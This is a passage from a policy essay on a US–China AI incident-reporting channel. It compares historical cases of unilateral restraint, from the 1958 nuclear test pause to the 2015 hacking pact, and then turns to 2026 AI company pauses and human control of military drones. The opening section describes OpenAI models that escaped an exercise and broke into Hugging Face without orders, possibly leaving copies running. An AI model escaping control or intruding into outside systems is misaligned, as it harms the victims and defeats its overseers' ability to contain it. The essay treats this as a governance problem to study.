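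Whether Washington would have owed Beijing an alert about Hugging Face depends on how an incident is defined. Under Bessent's September description, it probably would not have at first, because one American company's models had broken into another company. That would change if officials thought the models were still loose. Under his November description, Washington would have owed an alert because American models had carried out a serious attack. The rule based on the nuclear convention would also have required one until investigators could rule out wider damage. Hugging Face distributes models worldwide, including many from Chinese developers, and an intruder who altered those files could have harmed users in China.

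The convention also lists what a notification must contain, and most of its items have an equivalent in this case.

| Nuclear notification | Equivalent for Hugging Face | Risk of helping an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the models escaped and which outside systems they entered | Low |
| Facility involved | OpenAI, and the general purpose of the exercise | Low, though embarrassing |
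| Cause and likely development | That nobody ordered the attack, and whether any copy is still running | Low if the message leaves out how the models escaped |
| Character of the release | Network addresses, stolen accounts and altered files for defenders to look for | Moderate until the company has closed the accounts |
| Protective measures | Which passwords to change and which software to repair | High if no repair exists yet |

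A first message could have gone out within hours of OpenAI's discovery, with the first three items and a contact. The network addresses could have followed once Hugging Face had closed the stolen accounts, and details of any software flaw once a fix was available. Chinese developers could then have checked whether their own files on the site had changed, without learning how to make a model break into a company. Beijing would still have learned that OpenAI had models capable of this, but that became public anyway.

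### A line that rarely rings

Defenders of the channel can argue that it would be worth having even if it worked only once, because a secure line and a few duty officers cost very little compared with a cyber conflict that starts by mistake. Even critics of AI agreements can accept it. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing that limits American companies, and it counts crisis channels among the goals that would not limit them. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina considers a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic but supports communication about incidents because a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied.

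The case against the channel is that two presidents can announce it as an achievement and then do little to prevent the accidents it is supposed to report. By the time anyone sends an alert, a model has already escaped. Chinese officers used to object that military safety arrangements with the United States were like giving a speeding driver a seat belt, and an AI hotline could similarly make the AI race feel safer than it is. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to go further, with shared research and a way to define urgent safety concerns.

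The objection would be stronger if the channel had replaced something better. Trump had ruled out a slowdown before the summit, so the likely alternative was no agreement on incidents. But the channel could still become a substitute for substantive cooperation if the two governments don't define its terms. ChinaTalk suggests that a working group start with easy information sharing and build towards technical cooperation. Defining the channel's terms would be an obvious first task for that group.

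Joint or parallel exercises, which the Tsinghua scholar also recommends, would show whether the definitions worked. The July intrusion would make a good first exercise because much of it is already public. Each government could write out, hour by hour, the messages it would have sent and the replies it would have given. If the American team found it would have had nothing to send for the first three days, Washington would know it had to fix its own reporting rules before the channel to Beijing could be of much use.

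## When rivals have held back without a treaty

Without signing a treaty, rival states have several times promised to give up a weapon or a profitable kind of spying. That is usually a bigger sacrifice than sending a warning through the incident channel, which might embarrass a government. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) examined three early attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow and found that cooperation was more likely to last when neither side expected to gain on the other, leaders were thinking years ahead and cheating was hard to hide. Five cases from 1958 to 2015 suggest that it also matters how much each government wanted what it gave up.

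### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The offer angered President Eisenhower and put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it so that the laboratories could collect data while they still could. In August he offered to suspend testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October.

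Both countries then hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Americans had stopped. The US government knew about the late tests within days. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped, so his patience had apparently worked.

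Each side had given up its main way of improving its weapons, but officials in Washington disagreed about which side would lose more. The Defense Department expected further testing to narrow the American lead, yet it opposed a pause unless inspectors could verify it and it was part of wider disarmament. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought a pause would help the United States because it was ahead. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union, the weaker side, proposed the pause. Beijing's fear that an AI slowdown would keep China in second place is easier to understand, but Moscow's offer shows that a trailing country may still see some political advantage in a pause.

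Treaty talks stalled over how to detect small underground explosions. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said the United States would be free to test again from the end of that year, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Moscow had said in August 1959 that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Neither side was now committed to hold back until a set date, but both still did. However, Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with nuclear yields below a pound of TNT, which stretched the spirit of the pause. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

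Some in Washington opposed the pause throughout. Two days after John F. Kennedy won the 1960 election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission called in a speech for underground tests to resume soon. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. Even so, officials grew more worried that the Soviets might cheat later. In June Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a hostile meeting in Vienna, mostly about Berlin. Kennedy came home looking for a way to end the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

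The Soviet Union resumed testing first. It announced its decision on 30 August, exploded a bomb on 1 September and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports that Khrushchev justified the tests by saying the Western powers were threatening war over Germany. But the Soviet Union had been secretly preparing them for many months. The United States responded within two weeks with a hastily assembled series of underground tests that produced little useful data, and it did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

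The pause had lasted 34 months. The Americans could see a large test when it happened but not the preparations for it, so the side that broke the pause got a head start. Kennedy (1963) said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

### Cuts in bomb material, 1964

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors (Smith, 1964, *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output*). He challenged Moscow to follow. The cuts also fit his proposal, in the same speech, to reduce federal spending by $500 million. On 20 April he announced further cuts. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, these brought the total reductions to 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for enriched uranium, with the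 new uranium cut spread over four years.

Khrushchev made a statement of his own that day, and the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, announced a parallel decision within three days. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev had told Johnson that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors. He also promised to produce less uranium but gave no figure, partly because he did not know what France was planning. He called the step useful but limited and said it was "not a disarmament measure". In *The President's News Conference*, Johnson (1964) said the United States was cutting "unneeded" material, denied that there was any agreement or contract, and called the policy "restraint by mutual example".

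Realtime1960s' *LBJ addresses AP luncheon in New York* notes that nobody would inspect the Soviet Union's 1964 cuts in its production of bomb material. That may be why the cuts were possible. The United States had proposed an inspected halt to all production since the 1950s. Burr's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) shows that Moscow rejected this in the 1960s because its stockpile was smaller. A Soviet ambassador asked why his country should accept when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. Eisenhower had liked the idea partly because inspectors would give Washington access "all through the Soviet Union". In 1964 each government chose how much to cut and did not have to let inspectors in.

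The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons that year and has not resumed. The Soviet record is less clear. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that the largest Soviet enrichment complex could do about 1.8 million units of enrichment work a year in 1962 and about 6.2 million by 1971. The Soviet Union went on making uranium for weapons until 1988. Some of the new capacity produced fuel for power stations and for export, so these figures do not prove that Moscow broke its promise. The uranium promise specified no amount, so nobody could show whether Moscow had kept it. Podvig's account includes no graphite plutonium reactor built after 1965, which is consistent with the promise about the two reactors.

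Other countries' views of the exchange reflected their own disputes. China, then at odds with both superpowers, said the United States had tricked the Soviet Union.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had destroyed the stocks by 1973, and part of its main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

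Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs act slowly and the wind can blow them back, so they were of little use on a battlefield. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. And because biological weapons were cheap enough for poorer countries to make, a powerful country had good reason to discourage everyone from having them.

The decision helped produce the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union joined and then violated on a huge scale. Much of the secret work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President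 Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that Nixon's step had not convinced him and his colleagues. It should have been a convincing signal, since the United States destroyed weapons and put many of its specialists out of work, but they assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Soviet officials could read about the closure of a laboratory but could not rule out another one elsewhere, and they knew from their own programme how one could be hidden.

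The American policy has nevertheless lasted more than half a century. The United States was better off without these weapons whether or not the Soviets complied. The Soviet military evidently thought they were worth having, so one side may want a weapon that the other finds useless.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had thousands of tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, in several republics. The American and Soviet governments could both imagine a local commander or a thief getting hold of one.

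On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced, without negotiating first, that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union had taken nine years to negotiate the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991.

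By then the weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved that summer, and many of the American shells in Germany could have reached only Germany itself or countries that were becoming friendly. The American navy was largely glad to be free of the special guards and procedures that nuclear weapons at sea required. The United States also kept its air-dropped tactical bombs in Europe.

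Outsiders could see part of what followed. By May 1992 the tactical weapons had left the other former Soviet republics for Russia, and the United States completed its withdrawals that summer. But neither country let the other watch it destroy warheads, and Moscow did not say how many it had. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 run from about 12,000 to more than 20,000. Recent estimates put Russia's stock at between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads and the US stock at about 200. American officials have long complained that Russia did not finish the eliminations it promised, especially for its ground forces, and in 2023 Russia began to station tactical weapons in Belarus. Despite these gaps, the two countries gave up most of the weapons and have not brought them back in more than three decades.

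### Commercial hacking, 2015

Only one of the five promises involved China, the one Xi and President Barack Obama made on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments. China gave up a cheap source of foreign technology, while the United States gave up very little, since it said it did not steal for its companies anyway.

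The United States had applied pressure first. It charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to punish hackers with financial sanctions. Shortly before the summit, newspapers reported that he was preparing to use it. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

The American security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It had tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for China. The number of networks they were breaking into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. However, the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that American charges and publicity had contributed, along with Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which left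 less room for officers to hack for private profit. A company like FireEye sees only some victims, and hackers who become more careful will show up less often in its figures.

The agreement may have helped keep hacking down for a while. In 2018 the US trade representative accused China of continuing to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies alongside China's Ministry of State Security, in a campaign that continued after 2015. American officials said this violated Xi's promise, which Beijing denied. The improvement therefore lasted perhaps two years. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and the threat of economic penalties was less persuasive because China already faced them.

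### What the five cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might explain why restraint held or failed.

| | Both feared the outcome | What they gave up had limited value | Compliance was visible | Domestic interests agreed | A breach could be answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test pause, 1958** | Partly: fallout and the arms race, but each feared the other more | No | Large tests yes, very small ones and preparations no | No, American weapons agencies objected | Yes, but the United States was slow | Held for 34 months |
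| **Bomb material, 1964** | Partly | Yes for the United States, unclear for the Soviet Union | Hardly, on the Soviet side | Mostly, in the United States | Yes, by producing more | American cuts lasted, Soviet uranium cut unconfirmed |
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Partly | Yes for the United States, no for the Soviet Union | No | Mostly in the United States, not in the Soviet Union | Only after discovery | American policy lasted, Soviet programme grew |
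| **Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991** | Yes | Mostly | Withdrawals partly, destruction no | Mostly | Yes, by redeploying | Large cuts lasted, Russia's incomplete |
| **Commercial hacking, 2015** | No, China mainly feared sanctions | No for China | Partly, to victims and security companies | Partly | Yes, by charges and sanctions | Less hacking for about two years |

These cases best fit the explanation that restraint lasts when a state gives up something of limited value. The United States kept to its decisions of 1964, 1969 and 1991 even when it doubted that Moscow was keeping its side. Governments that promised to give up nuclear tests or stealing technology valued these more, and both promises failed within about three years.

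Fear helped most in 1991, when both governments wanted the same weapons under guard at the same time. Fear was not enough on its own, since both superpowers dreaded nuclear war in 1961 and still resumed nuclear testing that September.

Because the Americans could monitor compliance with the test pause, they knew at once when it ended, though monitoring did not prevent that. They could see very little of Soviet work on biological weapons, and that violation went on for nearly 20 years. The threat of a response also had mixed results. It seems to have persuaded Xi to negotiate in 2015, but Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961 even though he must have known that the United States would do the same.

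Five chosen cases cannot prove a rule. Even if each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most five. The cases are also famous, and because their outcomes are known, it is tempting to decide afterwards that a weapon was never worth much. They leave out offers that a rival ignored and states that held back without telling anyone. The conditions also overlap, since officials fight hardest for the weapons they value most.

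McDonnell advises separating a possible area of cooperation from other disputes. The quarrel over Berlin helped end the test pause, which supports this advice. Washington and Beijing have done the opposite by making their AI dialogue part of their trade negotiations.

A general slowdown in frontier AI would look more like the test pause than like the withdrawals of 1991. Both governments value what they would give up, many companies and officials would object, and either side could secretly prepare to race ahead. Keeping knowledge of biological weapons out of public models, as TC260 recommends, meets more of the conditions. Soviet history suggests that even this measure has a limit, since a government could remove the knowledge from its public models and keep an unrestricted model in a military laboratory.

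### Two companies that held back in 2026

Companies in both countries have recently given something up, and in each case the sacrifice has been measured. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking. The sacrifice does not seem to have hurt Moonshot commercially. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

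American officials can check part of this. The weights have been public since 4 November, so an American laboratory can run the model and see whether it scores about 81. It cannot confirm the score of 90.5 without the version Moonshot did not release, or tell whether anyone in China kept that version. Other developers could also train the missing skills back into the released model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its alignment methods, which aim to make a model act as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making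 models more capable.

The effect on the wider race is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 17 that Anthropic waits. This is unsurprising, since its competitors and its own researchers would keep working. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model harder to steal or easier to control.

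The rival government can learn little from either step about the other government's intentions. Even a Chinese government that wanted to attack American networks could let Moonshot sell a safer model while government hackers used a stronger one. Washington could reasonably conclude that Moonshot takes misuse seriously, and perhaps that Beijing does not forbid such caution. Beijing has no reason to treat six weeks at Anthropic as American policy when Trump opposes a slowdown. It also knows that Amodei wants to keep the chip controls on China.

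Governments could make such steps more informative by adopting them. If Beijing required every Chinese developer to remove the same kind of material, Washington could test the resulting open models and would learn something about the Chinese government. If Washington backed a delay for all American laboratories, it would risk part of a lead it openly values. A Chinese official would find that delay much harder to dismiss than one company's pause, provided there was some way to confirm it.

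### Human control of military decisions

The understanding that Bessent reported after Shenzhen meets some of the five conditions. Both governments have reason to fear that a machine could start a war by mistake, and commanders like to keep control themselves. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a loose promise of human involvement would have required little change in American practice.

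How much the two militaries would give up depends on how strictly they read the promise. No general is likely to want software to start a war, so keeping humans in charge of "major military actions", as Bessent also put it in the interview that AsiaOne carried, requires almost no sacrifice. That makes the promise easy to keep, but also poor evidence of good faith. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be a much greater sacrifice. A drone that waits for permission may lose to one that does not, and it becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. Under this stricter reading, the promise resembles the test pause, and each military would be tempted to prepare for the day it ends.

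Compliance is the weakest point. AsiaOne mentions unspecified "other safeguards" but no way to check them. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and its owner can switch from one to the other with a software update. A wrecked drone would show what it could do, but perhaps not who had given the order. Each government could respond to a breach by giving its own weapons more freedom, but it might also do so on a false suspicion. Fear of secret Soviet tests wore down American support for the pause in this way.

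The 1991 withdrawals suggest starting with visible objects that neither military badly needs. For instance, the two governments could each announce that they will not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels. Satellites could not prove that a particular drone was unarmed, but they could show whether drones had begun operating from either country's nuclear weapons bases.
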